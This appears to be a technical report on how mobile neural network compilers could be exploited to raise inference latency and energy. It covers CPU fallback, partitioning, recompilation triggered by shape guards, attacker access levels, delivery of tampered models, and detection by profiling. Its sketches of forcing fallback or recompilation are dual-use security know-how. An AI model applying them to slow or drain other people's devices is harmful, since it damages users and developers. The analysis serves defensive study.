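# How Neural Network Compilers Can Be Exploited to Raise Inference Cost on Mobile Devices

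## How a neural network is compiled for a phone and what a run costs

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of arithmetic. It takes in an array of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, combines them with stored weights in a series of steps, and outputs an answer, such as a label for the picture. Developers usually build and train networks on large computers, in a framework such as PyTorch. More and more apps run the finished network on the phone itself, which keeps the user's data on the device and doesn't require a connection.

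The framework's version of a trained model is poorly suited to a phone, so a deep learning compiler first turns it into code optimised for the phone's hardware. The gains can be very large. *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports that models on a recent Qualcomm phone chip ran up to 100 times faster on the NPU (neural processing unit, a block of circuits built for this kind of arithmetic) than on the general-purpose CPU.

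Savings like these depend on the NPU supporting the model's steps and the input having the size the model was compiled for. Some techniques help only when many intermediate values are zero or when most inputs are easy. If an attacker can make one of these conditions fail, the phone uses more time or battery on each answer, though the answer may still be right. Researchers call an attempt to do this an energy-latency attack.

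### One classifier, step by step

PyTorch's documentation page *Model Export and Lowering* contains a small image classifier. It takes a single-channel image of 16 by 16 pixels. A convolution slides eight filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, over the image, and a step named ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A second convolution applies 16 filters to the result, and another ReLU follows. The network then averages each of the 16 resulting maps down to one number and combines those numbers into ten scores, one per class. Each step is an operator, and the operators together with the data passing between them form the computation graph.

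A PyTorch model is written in Python. The compiler first removes the Python by tracing the model with an example input and recording the operators. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's current system for phones and smaller devices, does this with a tool called torch.export. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a static graph that includes the shape of every intermediate array. Another step breaks PyTorch's thousands of operators down into fewer than 300 basic ones, so that each hardware maker has fewer to support.

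When it records the model, the exporter fixes the input at the size of the example and optimises for that size, unless the developer declares a range of sizes. The developer also has to rewrite any "if" that depends on the data as a special operator. ExecuTorch does not support loops of unpredictable length, according to PyTorch, so the app runs the loop itself and calls the model once per iteration.

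The compiler can then simplify the graph. Constant folding means computing in advance the parts of the graph that depend only on fixed values. Fusion means merging several operators into one kernel, the machine code that carries out an operator on a given processor. In the sample classifier, the first convolution produces 1,568 numbers (14 by 14 positions for each of eight filters). Without fusion, one kernel writes all of them to memory, and a second kernel reads them back, sets the negative ones to zero and writes them out again. A fused kernel sets the negative numbers to zero before writing the results to memory.

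Many classifiers also have a batch normalisation after each convolution, which the compiler can remove by merging it into the convolution. After training, batch normalisation turns each value y into γ(y − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where all the Greek letters are constants. Since the convolution computes y as w·x + b, the two operators together equal a single convolution with weights γw/√(σ² + ε) and offset β + γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε), and the compiler can calculate both before the model ships. PyTorch lists this merger among the steps that ExecuTorch applies for phone CPUs. The merged convolution is mathematically equivalent to the original pair, though rounding can make their results differ slightly.

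Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018) fused operators with *TVM*, an early compiler of this kind, and got speedups of 1.2 to 2 times on a desktop GPU. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) show that the gain depends heavily on the model. On another desktop GPU, PyTorch's compiler sped up a chain of simple element-by-element operators 8.21 times. A block of two convolutions with batch normalisation, which is much closer to the sample classifier, gained 12 per cent. An attention block (the core of a language model) gained nothing, because fast library code already did nearly all of its computation. An attacker who only undoes fusion can remove roughly these gains at most, so the convolution block would lose its 12 per cent. To slow a model further, the attacker has to add work that the uncompiled model never did, such as copying data between processors.

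Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, with a small loss of accuracy. The developer can apply it to the captured graph, using each hardware target's rules for which operators to convert and how. Nachin and colleagues tried it on a small digit classifier running on a microcontroller, a far weaker chip than a phone's. The time for one image fell from 57.6 to 3.5 milliseconds, and the planned working memory fell from 101.2 to 3.8 KiB. The 8-bit version also used kernels that Arm had tuned for the chip, while the unquantised version used plain reference code, so quantisation does not explain all of the sixteenfold speedup.

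### Dividing the work among processors

A phone has a CPU, which can run anything; a GPU, which handles graphics and other highly parallel work; and often an NPU. ExecuTorch represents each accelerator with a component called a delegate, which has a list of the operators it supports. A partitioner searches the graph for stretches that use only those operators, and the delegate's compiler turns each stretch, called a partition, into a block of code for that processor. The rest runs on the CPU, which is called CPU fallback. Developers can rank delegates so that operators the GPU cannot run go first to a fast CPU library, and to the slow reference code only if the library cannot run them either.

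ExecuTorch gets its kernels from a different source for each type of processor. For phone CPUs, it uses XNNPACK, Google's library of hand-optimised code. For GPUs, it has a collection of small programs covering 76 operators. The runtime, the software on the phone that loads and runs the model, chooses among variants of these programs based on the input's shape and the GPU's design. For Qualcomm's NPU, ExecuTorch uses Qualcomm's own software.

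TVM took a different approach, and much of the later literature builds on it. Frameworks before 2018 relied on hand-written libraries, and every new fused operator needed a new entry in every library, for every chip and data format. TVM, by Chen and colleagues, separated an operator's formula from its schedule, meaning the order of its loops, how it cuts arrays into tiles, and what it keeps in fast memory. TVM generated many schedules for the same formula and searched for a fast one. The search space held billions of configurations, too many to time on real hardware, so a small machine-learning model predicted which would be faster, taking 0.67 milliseconds per prediction, and TVM timed only the promising ones. On a development board with an Arm mobile GPU, the resulting code ran 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as Arm's own library. TVM searched separately for each input shape in the network, so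 specialising code to a fixed shape has been part of how compilers gain speed since at least 2018.

ExecuTorch's last step is to write the compiled model to a .pte file. The core of the file is a list of instructions, which can call a kernel, hand a partition to a delegate, or jump to another place in the list. If the delegate supports every operator of the sample classifier, the list contains a single delegate call. If one operator in the middle is unsupported, the list becomes delegate, CPU kernel, delegate, and the data may cross between processors twice. On a real phone GPU, one vision model broke into 25 partitions. The file also fixes where each intermediate array will sit in memory because, according to PyTorch's *Architecture and Components*, reserving and freeing memory during a run takes noticeable time and power on small devices.

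This leaves very little for the runtime to do. For a toy model with one multiplication and one addition, Nachin and colleagues counted 9,272 CPU cycles, including loading, compared with 654,009 for PyTorch's previous mobile system.

They also timed MobileNet V3, a standard compact image classifier, on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. ExecuTorch took 0.51 milliseconds on the CPU, 2.20 on the GPU and 0.24 on the NPU. The GPU run used 16-bit floating-point numbers and the others used 8-bit integers, so the comparison is uneven. Still, the GPU was the slowest of the three for this model, so moving work to the CPU does not necessarily slow it down.

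### Compiling before shipping and compiling on the phone

All the steps so far can happen on the developer's computer, so the phone receives a finished file and doesn't have to compile anything. But the file is built for particular hardware. Android phones carry NPUs from Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and others, so a developer may have to prepare a file for each and make sure each phone gets the right one.

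Developers can instead ship a general model and let the phone compile it. LiteRT, Google's counterpart to ExecuTorch, allows both approaches on Qualcomm NPUs. Google's *Hardware acceleration with LiteRT Next* divides the process into compilation, which prepares the model for specific hardware, and dispatch, which runs the chosen operations there. Wang and colleagues recommend compiling large models in advance, since compiling on the phone can slow start-up and raise peak memory use.

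They give no figures for the delay. Wen and colleagues give some for a desktop GPU, where compilation happened on the first call. Their chain of simple operators took 1.78 seconds on that call and 0.134 milliseconds afterwards, against 1.101 milliseconds without compilation. Each later run therefore saved about a millisecond, and it took 1,843 runs to make up for the time spent compiling. The convolution block, which gained less per run, took 28,626 runs to break even. These figures can't be assumed to hold on a phone, but the tradeoff is the same. If something forces the device to compile again and again, compilation takes more time than it saves. A model compiled in advance avoids this problem, provided its runtime never compiles anything itself.

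### What a run costs

Inference cost is the time, energy, memory or arithmetic that one run of a model takes. Latency is the time from handing over the input to getting the answer. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so one watt for one second is one joule. The operation count is the number of arithmetic operations, and researchers often use it because they can calculate it without any hardware. For the sample classifier, the first convolution needs 14,112 multiplications, the second 165,888 and the final layer 160, or 180,160 in total.

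These measures do not always change together. Suppose a model normally runs on an NPU for 20 milliseconds at 3 watts, using 60 millijoules. If an attack moves it to the CPU, where it runs for 60 milliseconds at 2 watts, it uses 120 millijoules. Latency has tripled and energy has doubled, but the operation count has not changed, so a study that reported only that count would miss the attack. Operation counts can also overstate a slowdown. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that more arithmetic need not take proportionally more time, because memory traffic or the overhead of launching kernels may limit the speed.

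The usual yardstick for an attack is the amplification factor, the cost under attack divided by the cost of a matched normal run. For a cost measure M and an attacker's input x, Gu and colleagues define it as

AF(x) = M(x) / median of M over a set of normal inputs matched to x

where "matched" covers the model, the hardware, the batch size and how much else is running. If the attacker made x by altering an ordinary image, that image's own cost goes in the denominator. In the invented example the factor is 3 for latency, 2 for energy and 1 for operations, so a factor without its measure means very little.

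Most ways to get a misleading factor involve the denominator. Researchers must not choose the normal inputs by the quantity under attack, since the attack would then help set its own baseline. When a normal run uses almost none of the measured resource, a huge ratio may reflect a trivial change, and when it uses none, the ratio is undefined. On phones, the most obvious source of error is input size. A developer can export the sample classifier to accept images up to 1,024 pixels on a side. An image of that size needs about 1.27 billion multiplications, some 7,000 times as many as the 16-pixel image, simply because it is larger. Gu and colleagues count work as amplified only when an input looks ordinary in size but still requires far more work.

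Their formula covers attacks that alter the input. For an attack that alters the model, the natural baseline is the original model, run on the same phone with the same inputs.

To see where extra time can come from, it helps to write the time of a run as a sum:

time of a run ≈ compilation, if any + kernel times + transfers between processors

The sum is this report's own simplification. It leaves out time spent waiting for other apps and the slowdown when the phone gets hot, and it overstates the total when two processors work at once. To give energy instead of time, each term must be multiplied by the power the phone draws during that step. In this simplified account, an attacker who wants to slow a run has to trigger a compilation, make the kernels slower or more numerous, or add transfers.

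### Who could attack, and with what access

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of research on the security of AI models stored on phones, sorts attackers by what they can access. An input-level attacker controls only the data that goes into the model. A model-level attacker can read or change the model file. An execution-level attacker can observe or interfere with the process that loads and runs the model.

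Anyone can send a request to a server, but a phone's owner normally chooses its input, so Huang and colleagues regard control of the input as a strong and less practical assumption. They consider access to the model file more practical because every installed copy of the app contains the file, and an attacker can take a copy apart at leisure. Access to the running process is easy on the attacker's own phone but much harder on someone else's.

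This ranking needs some care when applied to attacks that raise inference cost. Much of the research behind it is about stealing models, which a thief can do on their own phone. Slowing down a model harms nobody unless the altered file reaches a victim, perhaps inside a repackaged app or as a download that a developer trusts, and that is a further assumption. DeepPayload, one of the attacks in the survey, shows that a shipped model can be changed. It takes a phone model apart into its graph, adds a branch and recompiles it, although its purpose is to cause wrong answers. The low rating for input-level attackers fits a camera app better than an app that processes pictures sent by strangers, though this is an inference that no measurement backs.

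An attacker can slow a compiled model without exploiting a compiler bug. A compiler bug breaks the compiler's own rules. ExecuTorch, for example, lets delegates rewrite their part of the graph as long as the result computes the same thing, so a delegate whose answers differ by more than small rounding errors is faulty and can be patched. But this rule doesn't limit how long the computation takes. An optimisation can follow it and still be fast only under an assumption, such as that the next input will have the same shape as the last one. If an attacker breaks that assumption, the compiled model still runs correctly, but slowly. There is no bug to patch, so the developer has to restrict the inputs, check the model's origin or accept a smaller speedup.

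There is very little direct evidence of such attacks on phones. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues lists ten entries under model stealing but only one energy-latency attack, by Wang and others. That attack uses sponge poisoning, which means training a model so that fewer of its intermediate values are zero. The survey describes the area as largely underexplored. An attack by Sang and others, which the survey files under another heading, could be counted as a second because it affects inference latency as well as the model's performance. However, it works by inserting malicious code into an app's image preparation, outside the model, and the survey does not describe it as involving the compiler.

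Huang and colleagues attribute the main obstacle to the variety of phone hardware. The poisoned model in the one listed attack raises inference cost only on a processor that skips zeros, and the same file may have no effect on any other chip. Results from servers, desktop GPUs and simulators can show that a mechanism exists, but whether it raises inference cost on a phone depends on which delegate, kernels and chip run the model.

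## Operators that fall back to the CPU

CPU fallback can slow a model because the CPU may take longer to run the operators it receives and because each switch between processors adds time. Developers run into this slowdown by accident, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from ordinary phone benchmarks, not from attacks.

### How a runtime cuts up the graph

*On-Device Neural Net Inference with Mobile GPUs* (Lee, Chirkov and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure in TensorFlow Lite, the Google runtime now called LiteRT. When an app loads a model, the runtime checks which operators in the graph the delegate supports. It groups connected supported operators into partitions and replaces each partition with a single "delegate node". The remaining operators run on the CPU by default. The GPU's driver then compiles the small programs that each partition needs, which can take a few milliseconds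 to seconds. The phone keeps the compiled programs until something clears them, such as an app update or a restart.

The CPU runs the graph's operators in order until it reaches a delegate node. The GPU stores an image's channels in groups of four, so the data may need rearranging before the GPU can use it. The CPU then queues the partition's programs, and the GPU runs them one after another without further help. If the next operator runs on the CPU, the CPU has to wait for the GPU to finish, and the data may need rearranging again. Lee and colleagues advise developers to avoid this synchronisation "at all cost".

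Suppose a GPU delegate supports everything in the small classifier described earlier except the first ReLU. The first convolution's 1,568 results, or 6,272 bytes at 32 bits each, then have to go to the CPU for that step and back to the GPU. The compiler also can't fuse the ReLU into the convolution, because the two run on different processors. The arithmetic is the same, but the run now includes two transfers and a wait.

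ExecuTorch partitions the model's graph before the model ships, but LiteRT can partition it on the phone, so two phones may split the same file differently.

Some compilers, including the one for Google's Edge TPU, split a model only once, so the first unsupported operator and everything after it run on the CPU. An unsupported operator near the start therefore moves far more of the model to the CPU than the same operator near the end. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) works through an example from the chip's documentation. A transformer rewritten to avoid multiplying two different sets of intermediate values should run entirely on the Edge TPU, but a version with ordinary attention moves to the CPU at the first attention score. Nobody has yet confirmed this by compiling the whole graphs on the devices.

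### What fallback costs on a recent phone

The most detailed measurements come from Nachin and colleagues, the developers of ExecuTorch. They used a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, which has a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, and the framework versions current at the end of March 2026. They timed 200 runs of each vision model after 10 warm-up runs.

ExecuTorch's GPU delegate ran two convolutional classifiers, MobileNet V3 and ResNet50, with no fallback. But it lacked four types of operator used by ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. These operators occur 72 times in the model, and the graph broke into 25 partitions. All four types belong to the attention mask, which marks the positions that attention should ignore, and they do very simple things such as multiplying by a constant or swapping true and false. Even so, the operators that fell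 back to the CPU took about 29 per cent of the running time. Copying data between the CPU and GPU took only 5–6 per cent.

So the transfers were not the main source of delay in this model. The CPU may have been running these operators with slow general-purpose kernels, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Swin-T, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image, had more unsupported operators (seven types and about 160 instances) but only 12 partitions, and fallback took about 22 per cent of its running time. The number of unsupported operators is evidently a poor guide to how much time they add.

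These shares limit how much a developer could gain by fixing the problem. If fallback operators take a share f of the running time, removing them entirely leaves 1 − f, so the model can speed up by at most

1 / (1 − f)

This limit is 1/(1 − 0.29), or about 1.4 times, for ViT and about 1.3 times for Swin-T. Eliminating the copying too would raise ViT's limit to about 1.5 times. The real gain would be smaller, since the GPU would still need time to run the operators it took over. ViT took 136 milliseconds on the GPU, so even the best case would leave about 88 milliseconds. The CPU alone took 65 milliseconds, though it used 8-bit integers while the GPU used 16-bit numbers.

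The gap is much larger on the NPU. The table gives the average time for ViT on the same phone, in milliseconds. ONNX Runtime is Microsoft's system for running models.

| Processor requested | ExecuTorch | LiteRT | ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, 8-bit | 65.0 | 115.9 | 84.5 |
| GPU, 16-bit | 136.1 | 329.5 | 168.5 |
| NPU, 8-bit | 3.8 | 91.0 | 175.9 |

Nachin and colleagues found that LiteRT and ONNX Runtime placed only a limited number of operators on the NPU, so most of the model ran on the CPU. LiteRT took 24 times as long as ExecuTorch, and ONNX Runtime 46 times. These ratios aren't amplification factors, because the three frameworks differ in more than delegation, and ExecuTorch's own developers ran the comparison. Within ONNX Runtime alone, however, the model took twice as long when requesting the NPU as when running on the CPU.

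In *Phase Matters*, Murthy, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested four image encoders, including ViT-B/16, on the same type of chip and found them 20 to 45 times faster on the NPU than on the CPU. Some of that speedup comes from quantisation, since the NPU used 8-bit integers and the CPU used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Still, falling back to the CPU slows a model far more if it normally runs on an NPU than if it normally runs on a GPU.

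Language models are a partial exception. Li, Qi and Chen (2026), in *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, ran four of them on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone with llama.cpp, an open-source runtime. llama.cpp's NPU code did not support the attention operator, so attention fell back to the CPU, where it took 1 to 1.5 times as long as in a CPU-only run. The extra time was spent synchronising the processors and copying and reordering data. During text generation, fallback made up 26 to 31 per cent of the total operator time on the NPU path, close to the figure for ViT. The NPU did the main matrix multiplications about 1.6 times as fast as the CPU, but the whole process was only 1.05 to 1.20 times as fast.

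The NPU was slower than the CPU at reading the prompt, partly because its software was less mature. Moving all the layers of one model to the NPU increased battery drain by 22 per cent for a prompt of about 320 tokens and by 51 per cent for one of about 1,280. Murthy and colleagues got the opposite result with a small vision-language model, which used 2.52 times less energy per request on the NPU. Forcing work back to the CPU could therefore raise or lower energy use, depending on the app.

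### Making fallback cheaper

*Parallax* (Tang, Dai and Chauhan, 2025) aims to speed up the operators that fall back to the CPU rather than prevent the fallback. Runtimes usually run the CPU parts of a graph one at a time, even when the graph contains branches that don't depend on each other. Parallax, a modified version of TensorFlow, finds these branches and runs them on several CPU cores at once. Each branch gets its own memory so that it can't overwrite another's data, and branches that would not fit in memory together run in sequence.

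Parallax also refuses to delegate partitions that are too small to be worth the trouble. Delegation saves time only if

L + F/R_acc + B/W < F/R_cpu

where L is the delay in starting the accelerator, F the number of multiply-and-add operations, B the bytes that cross between processors and W the memory bandwidth. R_acc and R_cpu are the speeds of the accelerator and the CPU. Tang and colleagues assume a delay of 0.2 milliseconds and a peak of 26 trillion operations per second, so the accelerator could have done 5.2 billion operations in the time it takes to start. To allow for differences between devices, they relaxed the minimum to one billion. By this rule, the sample classifier with its 180,160 multiplications should never leave the CPU.

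Parallax was tested with five models on a Google Pixel 6, a Huawei P30 Pro and a Redmi K50. It cut latency by up to 46 per cent compared with existing frameworks. That figure matches the result for Whisper-Tiny, a speech recogniser, on the Pixel 6, where the longest run took 3,142 milliseconds under ONNX Runtime and 1,706 under Parallax. The method helps only where the graph has branches. One part of Whisper with six branches ran 33 per cent faster, while parts with a single branch ran up to 4 per cent slower. Peak memory rose by 26.5 per cent on average. In CPU-only tests on the Pixel, energy use ranged from 30 per cent less than ExecuTorch's to 92 per cent more, depending on the model.

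For attacks, the baseline results matter more than Parallax's own. On the Pixel, TensorFlow Lite took 96 to 108 milliseconds to run SwinV2-Tiny, an image classifier, on the CPU alone, and 1,107 to 1,994 milliseconds with part of the model on an accelerator. Across the three phones, partial delegation made this model 7 to 22 times slower than the CPU alone. Tang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the overhead of switching between many small partitions. This is hard to reconcile with the 5–6 per cent that copying took in ExecuTorch's runs, but the phones, drivers and frameworks were all different. Transfer overhead can evidently range from minor to dominant depending on the system.

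### Why the same file is fast on one phone and slow on another

The clearest examples date from when Android apps reached accelerators through NNAPI, the Neural Networks API. Google introduced it in Android 8.1 as a common interface to every manufacturer's hardware, and each manufacturer supplied a driver. In *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020), Luo, He and colleagues ran six image classifiers on five phones, with and without NNAPI. The table shows the average time per image, in milliseconds, for two of the models on two of the phones.

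| Model | Phone | CPU only | With NNAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Galaxy S10e | 642 | 275 |
| ResNet50 | Honor V20 | 707 | 3,100 |
| DenseNet121 | Galaxy S10e | 439 | 2,595 |
| DenseNet121 | Honor V20 | 494 | 505 |

NNAPI more than doubled ResNet50's speed on the Samsung but made it over four times slower on the Honor. It slowed DenseNet121 badly on the Samsung and barely affected it on the Honor. A developer who tested on only one of the phones would have missed a serious slowdown on the other. Accuracy stayed the same in all of these runs (72.5 per cent for ResNet50), so checking it would not have revealed the slowdowns. Luo and colleagues attribute them to unsupported operators and the communication they cause. This explanation is plausible but not directly measured, because they did not publish a breakdown by partition.

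Ignatov, Timofte and colleagues (2019) had already warned in *AI Benchmark* that, in the worst case, a single unsupported operator between two accelerated parts "ruins the performance". They explained that new NNAPI drivers arrived with updates to Android itself, which could take up to a year, so two phones with similar chips might support different operators. Support also depended on the number format. Qualcomm's Hexagon processor, for example, could not run floating-point models at the time, so phones sent those to the GPU.

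Google deprecated NNAPI in Android 15. Google's *NNAPI Migration Guide* explains that on-device machine learning had come to need tools that update frequently, and names TensorFlow Lite in Google Play services as one of the replacements. Google's *Use LiteRT on Android* now describes LiteRT with Play services as Android's official runtime. Play services also delivers the GPU and NPU delegates, so Google can update them without waiting for a new version of Android. An update can presumably change a model's partitions even if the app and phone stay the same.

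Mobile hardware is still fragmented. LiteRT's accelerator for Qualcomm NPUs mainly covers phones with Snapdragon 8 and 8+ chips, according to InfoQ (2025), and Android Authority reports that Samsung has withdrawn its own Neural SDK. Developers can control how a model is partitioned by shipping a separate compiled version for each chip. If they ship a general file instead, its speed depends on the delegate available on the phone.

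### Could an attacker cause fallback on purpose?

A model-level attacker could, in principle, rewrite a graph so that the delegate supports less of it while the answers stay the same. The same calculation can usually be written with different operators, and a delegate may support one version and not another. Murthy and colleagues used such rewriting for the opposite purpose, to move more of a model onto the NPU. The image encoder of Phi-3.5-V, a vision-language model, could not run on the Qualcomm NPU in its original form. They fixed the input size, split the attention operator into plain matrix multiplications and made the conversions between number formats explicit. The few operators that still lacked support went to the CPU. Afterwards, 96.8 per cent of the arithmetic ran on the NPU, and the encoder's running time fell from 2,286 milliseconds on the CPU to 103.5.

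No one appears to have published a demonstration of this attack, on a phone or any other device. The one energy-latency attack in the survey by Huang and colleagues reduces the number of zeros in a network and does not involve delegation. Someone may have demonstrated the attack without publishing it, or in work that is hard to find, but for now it is an inference from benchmarks.

A rough formula gives an idea of what it could achieve. Suppose the operators that the attacker pushes onto the CPU normally take a share p of the running time, and take s times as long on the CPU. Then

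amplification factor ≈ (1 − p) + p·s + c

where c is the added time for transfers, as a fraction of the normal run. For ViT under ExecuTorch, the CPU took 17 times as long as the NPU. If that ratio held for every operator, moving a tenth of the NPU's work to the CPU would make the run about 2.6 times as long, before counting transfers. The same change to the GPU version might even speed it up, since ViT ran faster on the CPU than on the GPU. The 1.4 calculated earlier is no ceiling on the attack. It limits what a developer can gain by removing the existing fallback, while an attacker can add more.

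The attacker also needs a way to get the altered model onto someone else's phone. The automated pipeline in *DeepPayload* (2021), the backdoor attack mentioned earlier, tried to replace the models in 116 Android apps and failed on 62, in some cases because the app detected repackaging and in others because the tool could not decode the model. The attacker would still have to persuade victims to install the repackaged app. The paper lists two other routes, intercepting a model while the app downloads it or using a malicious app to overwrite a model kept in the phone's shared storage.

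An attacker who can repackage an app has easier ways to drain a battery, such as adding a loop that does nothing useful. Tampering with delegation makes more sense for someone who controls only the model, for instance by publishing a popular one that developers build into their apps. An attacker who controls only the input has fewer options, because the runtime has normally partitioned the model before any input arrives.

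This attack would also be unusually easy to detect. It slows the model only by leaving operators on the CPU, and a partition report lists which operators each delegate runs and which remain on the CPU. ExecuTorch's profiling tools record the running time of every delegate call and CPU kernel, and link each one to the model's source code. If the original model made one delegate call and the altered one makes 25, the developer can find the operators responsible, even if the two models give identical outputs.

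The comparison requires a clean copy of the model, though. Without one, a count of 25 partitions does not prove tampering, since an untouched ViT had that many on a current phone. The report's results also apply only to the phone and delegate that produced them. An attacker could choose operators that the developer's test phone supports but cheaper phones do not, and the developer's report would then look normal.

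## Recompilation when input shapes change

Some compilers produce new code when an input's size changes. An attacker who controls only the input has little influence over CPU fallback but could trigger this recompilation to slow inference. Researchers have measured the recompilation delay on desktop and server GPUs and, in one case, on a phone.

### Specialisation and guards

Code for a fixed input size is faster because the compiler can work out more in advance. In the small classifier from earlier, the first convolution turns a 16-by-16 image into 1,568 numbers, so the compiler can write a loop that runs exactly 1,568 times. For a 17-by-17 image, the convolution would need to produce 1,800 numbers, and the same loop would miss the last 232.

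A compiler that specialises code in this way must therefore check its assumptions before reusing the code. Each check is called a guard. *TRIDENT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in torch.compile, the PyTorch compiler behind the desktop GPU timings given earlier. torch.compile follows the Python program as it runs on a real input and records the operators in a graph. As guards, it records the conditions under which the graph is valid: the shapes, the number format, the device, and anything that decided which branch the program took, such as whether an array has at most 4,096 elements. It then caches the graph with its guards. On the next call, the runtime reuses a cached version whose guards all hold, or compiles a new one if there is none.

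Guard checks take time even when nothing needs recompiling. Liu and colleagues timed one short normalisation step on an Nvidia H800 server GPU, always with the same input shape. The compiled version ran at 0.43 times the speed of the uncompiled one. Skipping most of the guard checks raised this to 0.53, and other bookkeeping between the Python call and the GPU caused the rest of the slowdown. PyTorch lets developers drop guards, but the model can then silently give wrong answers if an assumption those guards would have checked is false.

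### Four new input sizes

Wen and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the input shape. They ran their chain of simple element-by-element operators on an RTX A6000, a desktop GPU, with PyTorch 2.3.1. They gave the compiler tables with 1,024 columns and 2,304, 3,584, 5,632 or 7,168 rows, shapes it had not processed before.

Under static specialisation, the guard on the number of rows failed every time, so the compiler ran four times. The four first calls took 2.529 seconds in total, or about 0.63 seconds each. Under dynamic compilation, the number of rows is a symbol whose value the kernel receives when it starts. The first table took 0.757 seconds, and each later one added less than 0.2 milliseconds. This cut the total by about 70 per cent, but the dynamic kernel ran 3.2 to 10.8 per cent slower than the specialised ones.

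Suppose a specialised kernel takes 10 milliseconds. The dynamic version would take 0.32 to 1.08 milliseconds longer on each call. Dynamic compilation saved 2.529 − 0.757 = 1.772 seconds at the start, so the number of calls that use up the saving lies between

1.772 / 0.00108 ≈ 1,600 and 1.772 / 0.00032 ≈ 5,500

The saving lasts for more calls when the kernel takes less time to run. In the earlier fixed-size test, the compiled chain took 0.134 milliseconds, so the saving would last for roughly 120,000 to 410,000 calls. Static specialisation makes sense for developers who expect many calls at a few stable sizes, but their apps would be worst affected if someone kept changing the size.

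For the 0.134-millisecond kernel, a call that triggers compilation takes about 4,700 times as long as a normal one, mainly because the normal run is so short. With the same compilation time, the factor for the 10-millisecond kernel is about 64. If one call in a hundred had a new input size, that kernel's average time per call would rise from 10 to about 16 milliseconds.

An attacker would eventually run out of new sizes, since the compiler keeps the versions it has made. PyTorch's default settings usually end the recompilation much sooner. According to PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes*, the first compilation treats all shapes as fixed, and the second treats the dimensions that have changed as dynamic. The four tables should then need two compilations. If something else keeps causing recompilation, PyTorch stops recompiling after eight attempts by default and runs the function uncompiled, unless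 the guards of an earlier version hold.

For a graph like this one, the limit would cap compilation time at about five seconds. But for the rest of the program's run, new inputs would lose the speedup from compilation, which is 8.21-fold for this chain.

Wen and colleagues tested one synthetic graph on one GPU and did not measure energy, so their figures can't be applied to whole models, which can take far longer to compile. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that compiling large recommendation models for training can take more than an hour. The causes include changing input shapes, a longer search for fast kernels, and missing cached files.

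### Guards that fail for other reasons

A guard can fail even when every input has the same shape. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies 123 bugs in TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that records the graph and its guards. The researchers took the bugs from closed GitHub issues from the year to 30 June 2025 that had linked fixes. They sorted the bugs with the help of language models, and two of the researchers reviewed the models' labels.

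Faulty guards were the root cause of 18 bugs, or 14.6 per cent. The compiler specialised too much in 11 of them, six times on a changing value and five times on a changing shape. The other seven involved missing or incomplete guards, which can let the runtime reuse code that is no longer valid and produce wrong results. Developers therefore can't simply remove guards to avoid recompilation.

In one of the 11 cases, a model had a counter that increased by one on every call. The compiler inserted a guard requiring the counter to keep its value from compilation. The guard kept failing, so the compiler kept producing new versions of the model, even though the arithmetic was the same each time. This is only partly a bug, because PyTorch treats whole-number attributes of a model as constants by default. According to its documentation, step counters can cause excessive recompilation, and a setting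 is available to prevent it.

The 14.6 per cent is a share of reported bugs, so it doesn't measure how often guards slow programs down. Yuan and colleagues excluded discussions of performance, so they probably missed many cases where the program gave correct results but the compiler ran too often. Seven of the bugs they kept caused timeouts, and six of those involved guards. They also generated 170 tests and ran them on PyTorch 2.10, exposing 23 more bugs, none in the guard category.

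### One compilation for all sizes

*DLCB* (Collins, Brandon et al., 2026) describes an Nvidia compiler that can avoid recompilation if it knows how many dimensions each array has. The compiler derives equations for the array sizes from the operators (for example, matrix multiplication requires the inner dimensions of its two inputs to match) and solves as many as it can in advance. The sizes that remain unknown become parameters of the kernel. Before each launch, a small program on the CPU calculates them and checks that they are consistent.

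Collins and colleagues compared compile times on the TorchVision collection of image models, using an Nvidia H100 server GPU and PyTorch 2.11. The median was 0.84 seconds for DLCB and 9.4 seconds for torch.compile. If every compilation took the median time, compiling for four input sizes would take 0.84 seconds with DLCB in its dynamic mode. With torch.compile, it would take about 38 seconds under static specialisation, or 19 seconds with the default two compilations.

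However, the resulting code is slower. On average, DLCB's static mode ran the models at 1.10 times the speed of uncompiled PyTorch, while its dynamic mode ran them at 0.92 times, which is slower than not compiling them. When the sizes are unknown, the GPU has to do more arithmetic to find each number in memory. The compiler also can't choose the best memory layout for convolutions, and its kernels often fail to use the GPU's widest memory operations. Collins and colleagues hope to recover some of the speed by treating a dimension as unknown only if it varies.

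Recompilation can still happen in the dynamic mode. DLCB looks up compiled code by the number of dimensions, the number format and the values of any scalar arguments, so a counter passed to the model as an argument would presumably still force a new compilation on each call.

### What phones still compile

An app whose model was fully compiled before shipping has nothing to recompile. Google's *Building real-world on-device AI with LiteRT and NPU* cites Argmax, which compiles its Android speech recognition models in advance. But several mobile runtimes can compile or re-optimise a model on the phone.

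LiteRT can compile a general model for the phone's NPU when the app loads it. Google recommends this for small models and gives timings for two models on two unnamed devices. On one device, loading ResNet-152, a large image classifier, took 7.5 seconds and 1.5 GB of memory with compilation, but 0.2 seconds and 355 MB with cached compiled code. On the other device, loading took 2.8 seconds with compilation and 0.4 seconds with cached code.

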